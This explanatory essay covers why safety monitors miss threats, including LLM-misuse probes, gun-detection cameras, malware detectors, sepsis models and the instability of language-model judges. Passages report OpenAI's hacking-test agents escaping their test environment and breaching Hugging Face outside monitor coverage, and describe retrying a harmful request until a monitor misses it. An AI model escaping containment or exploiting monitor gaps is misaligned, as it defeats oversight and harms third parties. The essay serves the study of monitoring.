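Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, since the harmful passage still scores +4 however much code surrounds it. But a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger one 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. In the study, the attention probe's false-alarm rate rose to 44% when the researchers switched it to using the highest score.

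The best compromise was a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a harmful passage still stands out. The probe missed 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, without training on any long examples.

Training on long prompts also worked, reducing the share of long attacks that the ordinary attention probe missed from 88% to 1.3%. But the activations for such long prompts didn't fit in the memory of the researchers' processors, and training took 22 times the resources. Developers can therefore prepare for a shift by collecting data that includes it or by finding a design that doesn't depend on what changes. Collecting data is more reliable when resources allow it, but both approaches require knowing in advance what will change.

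Replacing the probe with a language model that reads the whole prompt gave mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of long ones, but the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

The averaging probe's failure is more certain than the differences between the best monitors. Kramár and colleagues had 436 long attacks left after removing those that overlapped with the training data, but nearly all the published miss rates correspond to whole numbers of attacks out of 231. If the test used 231 attacks, the moving-window probe missed seven, and its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Real users' long prompts may also look different from short requests combined with code. Google has since drawn on these findings to put probes into its public Gemini products. However, the moving-window probe missed 26% of attacks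 that developed over several conversation turns, having seen only 41 such attacks in training.

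## Why monitors miss new and unseen threats

Google's researchers could test their probes only on kinds of attack they had thought of. A monitor in daily use also faces threats nobody has collected examples of, and some threats never reach it.

A monitor can miss a threat in three ways. The threat may never reach the monitor, as when a student brings a knife in through a door that has no scanner. It may reach the monitor but resemble nothing in the training data, as can happen with a new type of malicious software. Or the monitor may misjudge a familiar threat, as when a patient with ordinary sepsis gets a score just below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch the sepsis and might catch the new software, but it would not detect the knife. Unfamiliar and misjudged threats can be hard to tell apart, since most new threats resemble old ones to some degree. It is usually much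 easier to establish whether a threat reached the monitor.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of threats that come before the monitor at all, in a form it could recognise. If sensitivity refers only to those threats, then

overall detection = coverage × sensitivity

A monitor with 60% coverage and 95% sensitivity detects 57 of every 100 threats. Of the other 43, 40 never reach the monitor and it misclassifies 3. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase detections only to 60, whereas extending coverage to 80% with the existing model would increase them to 76.

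A developer can measure sensitivity in a laboratory, but coverage depends on where the customer installs the monitor, so a data sheet can't include it. Coverage can also fall after installation if people learn which doors have scanners. Extra coverage may catch fewer threats than the formula predicts, because the newly covered threats may be harder to recognise. A camera in a dim corridor may not match the 95% that another achieves in a bright entrance hall.

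### The Antioch High School shooting

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded other students and then shot himself. Undark reports that he fired ten shots within 17 seconds. The school had no metal detectors and relied on software from the Virginia company Omnilert to search security camera footage for visible guns. The district had approved a $1 million contract for the software in 2023, according to Futurism. It raised no alarm before the shooting began.

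Omnilert denies that the software malfunctioned. In a statement reproduced in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company said that the district had chosen to run it on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of those cameras was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. Omnilert also believed that the gun had stayed hidden until the student was in the cafeteria.

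The school district gave a slightly different explanation. A spokesperson said the student "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", according to the legal complaint described in NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. Distance could explain the miss if the software received images in which the gun was too small to recognise, but not if the gun was out of the frame. The camera's footage should show which account is right.

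Antonyous Henin, a student who was shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. He alleges in his complaint that Omnilert knew or should have known about "significant operational limitations" that could cause failures in an emergency. He also quotes the company's advertising, which promised to detect guns "before a shot is fired".

This was arguably not a miss by the monitor, because the software never received a picture showing the gun. A guard watching the same screen would not have seen it either. Omnilert points out that the same cafeteria camera later triggered an alert when police officers drew their guns. That is good evidence that the software was running, but we can learn little from it about how reliably the software would have spotted a student's handgun.

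The opposing argument is that the district was paying for a warning about guns in the school, not a correct analysis of one camera's view. Three-quarters of the cameras weren't running the software, so a gun outside its view was foreseeable. The lawyer Timothy Pastore explains in Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) that Omnilert could be liable if it failed to tell schools how much depended on camera placement, lighting and distance, even if the software worked as designed. The complaint separately accuses the installer of setting up the cameras negligently. The case was still pending when Pastore wrote.

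If Omnilert's account is correct, no amount of training would have helped the model detect the gun at Antioch, so an engineer deciding whether to retrain it should leave the case out. A school deciding whether to buy the system should still count it as a miss, because the students were as unprotected as they would have been if the gun had been in clear view and the software had failed to recognise it.

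Omnilert told Undark that it now recommends running the software on all eligible cameras, where feasible. Wider coverage would help if someone drew a gun in a corridor and walked to a classroom. But if the student at Antioch hid his gun until he started shooting, no camera could have given a warning before the first shot, and an alert at that moment would have left 17 seconds to act. The district has since put the software on more cameras and added Evolv's scanners, which can detect hidden weapons at the door but also cause the false alarms described earlier.

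### A gap in OpenAI's monitoring

Coverage can also have gaps when the threat is another AI system. On 8 and 9 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the monitors that read its models' reasoning had focused on internal coding work, not on research workloads such as these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although it made that estimate after seeing the attack.

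Besides coverage, the response to an alert was also a problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a separate security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff investigated it, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

### The closed-world assumption

Even with full coverage, a monitor can only compare a new case with what it learned in training. Most classifiers rely on a closed-world assumption that every new case will belong to one of the classes in their training data.

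Suppose a camera monitor knows only guns and phones. It computes a score for each, z_gun and z_phone, and converts them into a probability with the usual formula:

P(gun) = e^z_gun / (e^z_gun + e^z_phone)

If a hand grenade scores −1 as a gun and 3 as a phone, the monitor reports a 2% chance of a gun and a 98% chance of a phone. The grenade is neither, but the two probabilities have to add up to 100%, so they show only which class fits better, not whether either fits well. If the grenade looked even less like a gun, the monitor could report an even higher chance of a phone.

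Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson applied this point to network security in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new, whereas people hoped intrusion detection would catch new attacks. Spam filters work well because their developers have plenty of examples of both spam and ordinary mail. Developers of intrusion detectors often have few attacks to learn from, so many of them train only on normal traffic and treat everything else as suspicious. That works only if the training data contain every kind of normal traffic, but network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities turn up all the time.

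### Why shuffled tests hide the decay

Some of the best evidence on unfamiliar threats comes from malware (malicious software), because researchers have large collections of dated examples. Published Android malware detectors have achieved F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, so it is high only when both are high. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that such scores are commonly inflated, partly because researchers had split their data into training and test sets without regard to date.

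In the usual test of a malware detector, researchers shuffle the apps from all years, train on nine-tenths of them, test on the remaining tenth and repeat until every tenth has been tested. But malware comes in families of programs that share code. If a family has three members in the data, the chance that all three land in the same tenth is only 1 in 100. The detector has therefore nearly always trained on a close relative of the app being tested, sometimes one that appeared years later. In real use, new families appear after training has finished.

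Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They tested Drebin, a simple linear detector, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same information about each app. For the realistic test, they trained both detectors on apps from 2014 and never updated them.

| F1 score | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
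|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| First year after training | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second year | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Third year | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fourth year | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Over the four years, the average monthly sensitivity was about 39% for Drebin and 40% for DeepDrebin. Retraining Drebin on data that was 95% malware raised its average sensitivity to 75%, but also increased its false alarms from 3,201 to 48,891.

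In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) built a newer dataset that covers a longer period, with about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four standard detectors on apps from the first two years. The table gives the results for the detector that did best on apps from those same years.

| Apps tested | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 (months held back from training) | 1.7% | 2.7% |
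| 2016–17 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The false-alarm rate improved while the miss rate became very high. A security team that judged this detector by the quality of its alarms would have seen nothing wrong. The miss rates are averages, and they varied a lot from year to year (standard deviations of 31 and 23 percentage points), so the detector's performance did not decline smoothly.

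New malware families alone could cause a fall this large. Suppose a detector catches 98% of malware from families it knows and 20% from families it doesn't. Its sensitivity is 98% when every threat comes from a known family, but drops to about 36% (0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 20%) when four in five come from new ones, even though it detects each type as well as before. New families are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other software changes too and concept drift can add to the decline.

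*AsmRAG* (2026) found a less steep decline when it tested malware detectors on programs first seen between June 2023 and December 2024. An older detector's F1 score fell from 0.948 in the earliest quarter to 0.905 in the latest. The paper's own detector, which looks up known programs with similar functions, fell only from 0.968 to 0.951. The test covered just eighteen months, compared with LAMDA's twelve years, but Drebin had lost far more than either detector by its second year. Kan and colleagues also found less drift in Windows malware and malicious PDF files, so the rate of decay on Android may not apply elsewhere.

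Even for Android, the amount of decay depends on how researchers collect the apps. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) compared two datasets that followed the *TESSERACT* rules and covered the same years. All five detectors tested scored consistently higher on one. In the harder dataset, new malware families steadily replaced those from the training year, while the easier one had no clear trend. The easier dataset also included an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus programs had flagged it, compared with 4 for the harder one. This higher threshold probably left out subtler cases.

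Chow and colleagues report that old malware comes back, and their industry partners confirmed that some of it still circulates years after it first appeared. A detector trained on old families therefore stays useful for longer than it would appear to in a test that sorts malware only by the date it was written.

Unrecorded misses probably make all these results look too good, as they do in hospitals. Kan et al. and Haque et al. both counted an app as harmless if no antivirus program had flagged it, so their miss rates cover only threats that someone eventually discovered.

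### How a monitor can score unfamiliarity

One response is to add a second check for whether a case resembles the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The simplest version treats low confidence as a sign that a case is unfamiliar. This can fail when the monitor is confident about an unfamiliar case, as it was with the grenade, where its confidence was 98%.

A more direct method measures how far the case lies from the training data. Suppose past patients had an average temperature of 37.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an average heart rate of 80 with a standard deviation of 15. A patient with a temperature of 39.0 °C and a heart rate of 125 is 4 standard deviations above the average temperature and 3 above the average heart rate. If the two measurements are independent, the combined distance is √(4² + 3²), or 5. Real systems usually measure distance between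 a neural network's internal representations, because raw measurements can differ in ways that don't matter.

To judge whether a distance of 5 is unusual, the developer can compute the same distance for, say, 999 familiar cases that the model didn't train on. If 19 of them are at least as far out as the new patient, the patient's p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 2%. A hospital that treats patients with p-values below 5% as unfamiliar would set this patient aside. It would also set aside about 5% of familiar patients, so this check has its own threshold and false-alarm rate.

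*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes several tools that malware researchers have built to handle unfamiliar programs. Transcend and its successor Transcendent withhold a verdict when the detector's confidence in it is low, and CADE picks out unfamiliar programs and identifies what is new about them. An analyst can then examine those programs by hand, and the results can be used in the next round of training.

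None of these scores measures danger. A student carrying a cello may be the most unusual case a school scanner sees all year, while a student with a small knife in an ordinary bag may look like everybody else. Attackers also have a reason to look normal. Flagging every unfamiliar case would produce many false alarms and still miss threats that look normal, but ignoring unfamiliar cases would let new threats through. The remaining option is to refer unfamiliar cases to a person, which works only if there are few enough to review.

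### When unfamiliarity can be learned

Better algorithms and more data can improve these checks, but only up to a limit. Zhen Fang and colleagues studied such limits mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). In their set-up, a method trains only on familiar cases. It succeeds if, as it gets more training cases, its error approaches the lowest error that any rule available to it could achieve, whatever the unfamiliar cases are like.

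Researchers have proved that no method can distinguish unfamiliar cases from familiar ones in general if the two can overlap. For example, suppose two hospitals have identical training data, in which 10% of patients have a certain blood result, R. After launch, half of all new patients at each hospital are of an unfamiliar kind. None of these unfamiliar patients has result R at the first hospital, while all of them do at the second. The model has to decide whether to treat patients with R as familiar, but the identical training data gives it no basis for deciding differently at the two hospitals.

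| Share of all patients misclassified | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Treat R as familiar | 0% | 50% |
| Treat R as unfamiliar | 5% | 5% |

The best choice differs between the two hospitals, but the training data are the same, so they can't be used to distinguish one hospital from the other. Adding data from another million familiar patients wouldn't help, because the missing information is about unfamiliar patients.

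Fang and colleagues also showed that learning can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the model has limited complexity. They found that the task is learnable under other conditions, such as when there is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the model is flexible enough to represent every way of dividing them up.

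The theorems rule out a method that works against every possible kind of novelty, but a particular check can still work well against the kinds that a hospital meets, such as missing laboratory results or a faulty sensor. However, a good result on one kind of unfamiliar case is weak evidence about other kinds, and the developer can't fix this by collecting more ordinary cases.

### A sepsis model that can decline to answer

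COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, uses a check of this kind. Supreeth Shashikumar and colleagues introduced it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021). The model compares each new patient's data with stored examples of past patients, some with sepsis and some without. If the patient resembles neither group closely enough, it labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

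COMPOSER was developed and tested on data from 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments at two US health systems. Its AUC was 0.925 to 0.953 in intensive care and 0.938 to 0.945 in emergency departments. Out of more than six million predictions, the model abstained on roughly 20% of those for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it.

The check was meant to reduce false alarms, many of which come from wrong or missing data. If the undecided cases would have set off alarms as often as the others, declining to answer them would remove 20% of the false alarms and 8% of the correct detections. The tradeoff is better if garbled records cause more than their share of false alarms, which is the reason for having the check.

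By these figures, unfamiliar patients were less likely to have sepsis. The model labelled 8% of predictions indeterminate for patients with sepsis and 20% for patients without it, so the label multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.4. If 2% of a hospital's predictions concerned patients with sepsis, the model would leave 1,976 out of 10,000 undecided, and only 16 of those would concern a patient with sepsis. A nurse who checked all the undecided predictions would review about 124 for each one that concerned a patient with sepsis.

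If nobody checks those 16 cases, they are misses. The model in effect covers only 92% of septic cases, and if it catches 80% of the ones it scores, it detects 0.92 × 80%, or about 74%, of them overall. A developer who reported only the 80% would leave out the hardest cases for the model.

The loss is probably smaller when counted by patient. COMPOSER makes a new prediction every hour, so a patient with too little data at nine o'clock may get a proper score at ten, once the blood results are back. The patients most at risk of being missed are those who remain unfamiliar to the model throughout their stay, because their illness or treatment was not in the training data.

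## Why the same case can get different risk ratings

It is useful for COMPOSER to change a patient's rating in response to new blood results. But a monitor may also rate the same record differently for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as being run an hour later or after someone rewords a sentence, so whether the patient gets help depends partly on luck.

Instability is a change in a monitor's output on a case whose real risk has not changed, whereas in distribution shift the cases themselves change. It takes four forms:

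| Kind of instability | What stays the same | What differs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Model and input | Random choices and rounding | Flip rate |
| Trivial changes in input | Model and the facts of the case | Wording, format, irrelevant details | Flip rate, minus the rate on repeated runs |
| Equally accurate models | Training data and overall accuracy | Arbitrary choices during training | Ambiguity and discrepancy |
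| Replacement | The case | The model's version or vendor | Churn |

### Identical requests, different answers

Many newer monitors are language models prompted to say whether a case is dangerous. The model writes its answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "dangerous" has a probability of 30%, about three in ten identical requests will raise an alarm. Developers can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. They can also use the 30% directly as a risk score.

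Even then the output can vary, because the probabilities change slightly from one request to the next. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by an AI company, traces these changes to rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

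Servers process requests from different users in batches. To keep the whole processor busy, the software splits up the additions differently for small and large batches, which changes their order. A user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Engineers often blame the changing order on parallel processors that finish at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times, the results were identical.

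To measure this effect, Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, all with the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 responses began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical. This software was slower, and in a separate test on a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

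The experiment counted different texts, and a monitor that outputs a single word would change its verdict much less often. The risk is greater for models that write out a long analysis before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead these reasoning models to different chains of thought and affect their accuracy. Changing the number or type of processors had similar effects, so a monitor tested on one set of machines may answer differently on another.

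### Flip rates and the alarm threshold

The flip rate is the share of repeated runs that give a different verdict. Some researchers compare every run with the first, and others compare all possible pairs. If a monitor raises an alarm on a given case with probability q, two independent runs disagree with probability

2 × q × (1 − q)

This is highest, at 50%, when q is one half. It falls to 18% when q is 90% and to 2% when q is 99%.

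A case is most likely to switch between alarm and no alarm when its score is near the alarm threshold, because a small change in the score can change the result only there. If a monitor raises an alarm at scores of 50 or more, and its score for any given case varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2, the switches will occur mostly in cases whose average score is within a few points of 50.

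| Average score of the case | Runs with an alarm | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 52 | 84% | 27% |
| 54 | 98% | 4% |
| 56 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The overall flip rate thus depends on both how much the scores vary and how many cases score close to the threshold. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) measured how facts about people, such as being a caregiver, changed which of two people language models chose in medical allocation. Being a caregiver shifted DeepSeek V4 Flash's probabilities more than any other attribute shifted any model's, but it flipped only 19% of the choices because some of the starting probabilities were well below the 50% threshold. GPT-5-mini's probabilities moved less, but 81% of its choices flipped.

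Repeated runs of real models also show disagreement concentrated in a few cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two language models choose repeatedly between pairs of responses to 29 tasks, with random sampling switched on. On average, about 14% of the verdicts flipped. Many tasks had no flips, but eight per model had flip rates above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, which can happen when ten runs split five and five, because 25 of the 45 possible pairs of runs then disagree. The 14% may not carry over to safety monitors, because 29 tasks is a small sample and choosing the better of two responses is a different task from spotting threats.

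Overall accuracy can stay the same even when individual ratings change. In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, ChatGPT sorted 150 invented messages by urgency twice and got 140 right each time. But the number of emergencies it rated correctly rose from 46 to 49 out of 50, and the number of non-urgent messages it rated correctly fell from 49 to 46. At least six messages had changed rating. A clinic that relied on the first round would have missed four emergencies, compared with one in the second.

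People who want to get past a monitor can exploit inconsistent ratings by trying again. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites evidence that language models often switch between refusing and obeying the same harmful request. If a monitor randomly misses a request one time in ten, someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once, unless the operator blocks the account after an earlier alarm.

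### ChatGPT Health and the effect of added context

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives medical guidance, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested its advice on how urgently to seek care. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Each of these 60 vignettes ran in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether the text included a misleading remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct level for each vignette,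 or two neighbouring levels where both were reasonable.

In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the service told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also recommended more urgent care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to clearly non-urgent cases, though it never sent those patients to the emergency department.

The 52% miss rate is a weak estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. All 64 responses came from four vignettes about two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and 28 of the 33 misses were asthma. A referee in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) pointed out that changing details that barely affect the output does not produce 960 separate tests. When the researchers tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis,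 the service missed none in 128 responses.

The misleading remarks did affect the advice in borderline cases, where the share of changed recommendations rose from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). Each prompt ran only once, so nobody can tell which individual changes were random, but the 3.3% is a rough baseline. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that most changes were towards less urgent care, but this was only 21 of 40, perhaps because some of the remarks exaggerated the danger instead of playing it down. Of the 32 recommendations that changed after a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

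More worryingly, adding normal laboratory results to a case can stop ChatGPT from showing suicidal users its crisis-line banner, which depends on a separate monitor. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results but in none of the 16 with normal results, even though normal blood tests do not make a suicidal patient safer. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had.

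### The format of the answer

The format of a question can matter as much as its content. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other language models on the same 60 vignettes, without the variants. It compared the original clinical wording with a rewrite in a patient's voice, and compared answers limited to the four levels with free-text answers. Two of the six models also converted all the free-text answers into levels. The table shows how often the six models missed the four emergencies.

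| | Answer as a letter | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

So a miss rate close to ChatGPT Health's 52% could come from the format alone. When the prompt used the patient's wording and allowed a free answer, every miss was advice to be seen the same day, usually with instructions to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The converters classed this as care within 24 to 48 hours. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how someone scores it. They also did not test ChatGPT Health, which had missed one of the same four vignettes when no context was added.

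In an asthma case that the team wrote for an earlier experiment, the effect was reversed. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to answer with a letter, it chose the emergency level in 0 of 25 runs, but in free text it recommended emergency care in all 25. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs with letters and all 25 in free text. Two of Anthropic's Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. A developer who only repeated runs in one format would have found Gemini stable and missed that its recommendation changed with the format.

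OpenAI objected to the original study because people are meant to use ChatGPT Health in a conversation with follow-up questions, according to DHInsights. The researchers replied that a system that underrates clearly described emergencies is unlikely to do better with incomplete descriptions from real patients. But many of the free answers in the second study included requests for the information that would have settled the matter. Testing OpenAI's objection would require a conversation in which the patient replies, and neither team ran one.

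Irrelevant details can also change verdicts on hate speech. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that cues to a speaker's identity flipped language models' classifications, at rates that varied between ethnicities, and that larger models were more robust. To measure such effects, researchers have to subtract the flips that would have happened anyway. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) estimates how often these occur, which it calls "jitter", by running identical inputs several times through each model. If a model changes 8% of its verdicts after a rewording and 5% when nothing has changed, the rewording accounts for about three percentage points. Using six reruns instead of three moved the estimated jitter by at most 0.4 points, so a few reruns seem to be enough to estimate average jitter over many cases.

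### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose two monitors are each right in 95% of 10,000 cases, so that each makes 500 errors. If there are only two possible verdicts, the monitors disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong. They never disagree if they make the same 500 errors, and they disagree on 1,000 cases, or 10%, if they have no errors in common. In general, for error rates e₁ and e₂,

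|e₁ − e₂| ≤ disagreement ≤ e₁ + e₂

as long as the two rates add up to no more than 100%. Disagreement about threats can be much larger. Two sepsis models that each catch 60% of septic patients could disagree on up to 80% of them, because the 40% that one misses may all be patients whom the other catches.

Models that give the same case different risk ratings can come from the same training data. Training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the cases in a random order, so separate runs can produce different models that fit the data about equally well. Suppose every gun in a scanner's training data is both heavy and gun-shaped. One model may rely on weight and another on shape. They will agree on every ordinary gun and do equally well in testing, but only the model that relies on shape might detect a light plastic gun.

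Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, a term that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They retrained models, including some for medical imaging and predictions from patient records, while changing little more than the random starting point. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary test data but differently on tests designed to resemble new conditions. Whether a hospital's monitor works with a new kind of scanner may therefore depend on the random starting point used to train it.

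*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of how much such arbitrary choices matter. Both compare the best model with every other model whose error rate is higher by no more than a small amount, such as one percentage point. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one of these other models disagrees with the best one. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single one disagrees with it.

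Imagine 100 patients and three competing models. The first disagrees with the best model on patients 1 to 5, the second on patients 4 to 8 and the third on patients 9 and 10. Discrepancy is 5%, because no single model disagrees on more than five patients. Ambiguity is 10%, because ten patients could get a different verdict depending on which model the developer chose.

*Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) summarizes results on COMPAS, a set of records used to study predictions of reoffending in the United States. When competing models could be up to one percentage point less accurate than the original, switching to one of them could change over 17% of predictions, and 44% of people could get a different prediction from at least one of them. The researchers searched for these worst cases, and two models trained in ordinary development would usually disagree less. In a version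 of the data about violent crime, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African Americans, compared with 37.2% of white people.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the measures to risk scores by calculating the range of scores that equally good models could give each person. For predictions of rearrest, ambiguity was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans, so the group with the least certain predictions varies with the data and method. The results also depended on whether "equally good" meant a similar training error, AUC or calibration. A developer who reports ambiguity needs to say which of these criteria was used.

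### New versions and new vendors

Churn is the share of cases whose verdict changes when a new version of a model replaces an old one. By the same inequality, if an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, churn could be anywhere from 2% to 18%. Any churn above 2% means the new version gets some cases wrong that the old one got right.

Suppose an old sepsis model catches 60 of 100 septic patients and its replacement catches 70. The new model may catch the same 60 and ten more, or it may catch only 40 of the 60, along with 30 whom the old one missed. Sensitivity is 70% either way, but in the second case the new model misses 20 patients whom the old one caught, and nurses who had learned which patients the old model tended to miss would have to learn this again for the new one.

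Retraining combines several causes of churn. The developer adds new data, the random choices in training come out differently, and the design may change. The scale may change too. For example, researchers tested the first Epic sepsis model at a threshold of 6 and the second at 25. Customers who use a language model over the internet may not control when the vendor updates it. The results of the ChatGPT Health study apply only to the version running over three days in January.

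Switching to another vendor can change ratings even more. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven hate speech detection systems on more than 1.3 million sentences. They built most of the sentences from a template that combined one of 125 groups with a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call for hostility or harm. They gave every system the same sentences, at temperature zero where the vendor allowed it, so variation between repeated runs can explain little of the difference between systems.

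| Average score for hateful sentences | All groups | About Christians | About "woke people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Google's Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

OpenAI's moderation service gave sentences about Christians an average score of 0.81 and sentences about "woke people" an average of 0.42. This gap is much wider than GPT-4o's, although OpenAI makes both.

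If each system uses its own scale, their scores can differ more than their verdicts do. Fasching and Lelkes estimated that Mistral's service flags a sentence at scores above 0.63 and OpenAI's at about 0.40. A platform that switched from Mistral to OpenAI and kept the old threshold would miss hateful sentences that OpenAI's own setting would flag. But thresholds can't explain all of the disagreement. For positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 and OpenAI's gave 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count high scores here as false alarms, though a platform might reasonably want to remove praise for the Klan. The sentences are artificial and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so it is uncertain how much the systems disagree on real posts today.

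### Whether a stable monitor is a reliable one

Stability has advantages. A company can't reproduce a past decision if the same input gives a different answer each time, and *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) argues that this makes its audit records unreliable. Flips are also evidence of error, because when two runs on the same case disagree and only one verdict can be correct, one of the runs is wrong. A monitor with a flip rate of 14% must therefore be wrong in at least 7% of its runs.

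A monitor can be consistent and still give the wrong rating every time. The deterministic model in that paper has a flip rate of zero by design, and would have the same rate even if its advice were bad. Gemini was also perfectly consistent on the asthma case, at 0 out of 25. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* reports that earlier studies in medicine, education and professional testing found only a weak correlation between consistency and correctness.

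Rewarding stability can favour the wrong model. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images, and labelled an answer "Dangerous" if it stayed the same when the question was reworded but did not really depend on the image. On one set of chest X-rays, LLaVA-Rad changed only 1.5% of its answers, the lowest rate in the study, and the other 98.5% were "Dangerous". MedGemma changed 81.7% of its answers, and 9.1% were "Dangerous". Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the two rates was −0.89. Some of that correlation is automatic, because an answer that changes can't count as "Dangerous". An answer that ignores the image may also still be right by luck. But a buyer who chose the model that changed the fewest answers would have chosen one whose answers hardly depended on the X-rays.

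A model's stated confidence doesn't solve the problem either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 that missed an emergency.

### What averaging several runs can fix

Developers can run a monitor several times and use the average score or the majority verdict. To see what this does, suppose that

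score = true risk + shared error + random error

where the shared error is the same in every run on a given case. Averaging n independent runs divides the standard deviation of the random error by √n, so four runs halve it. The shared error stays as it was.

The table shows how majority voting changes how often a monitor catches a particular threat, comparing a single run with the majority result of five independent runs.

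| One run | Majority of five |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% |
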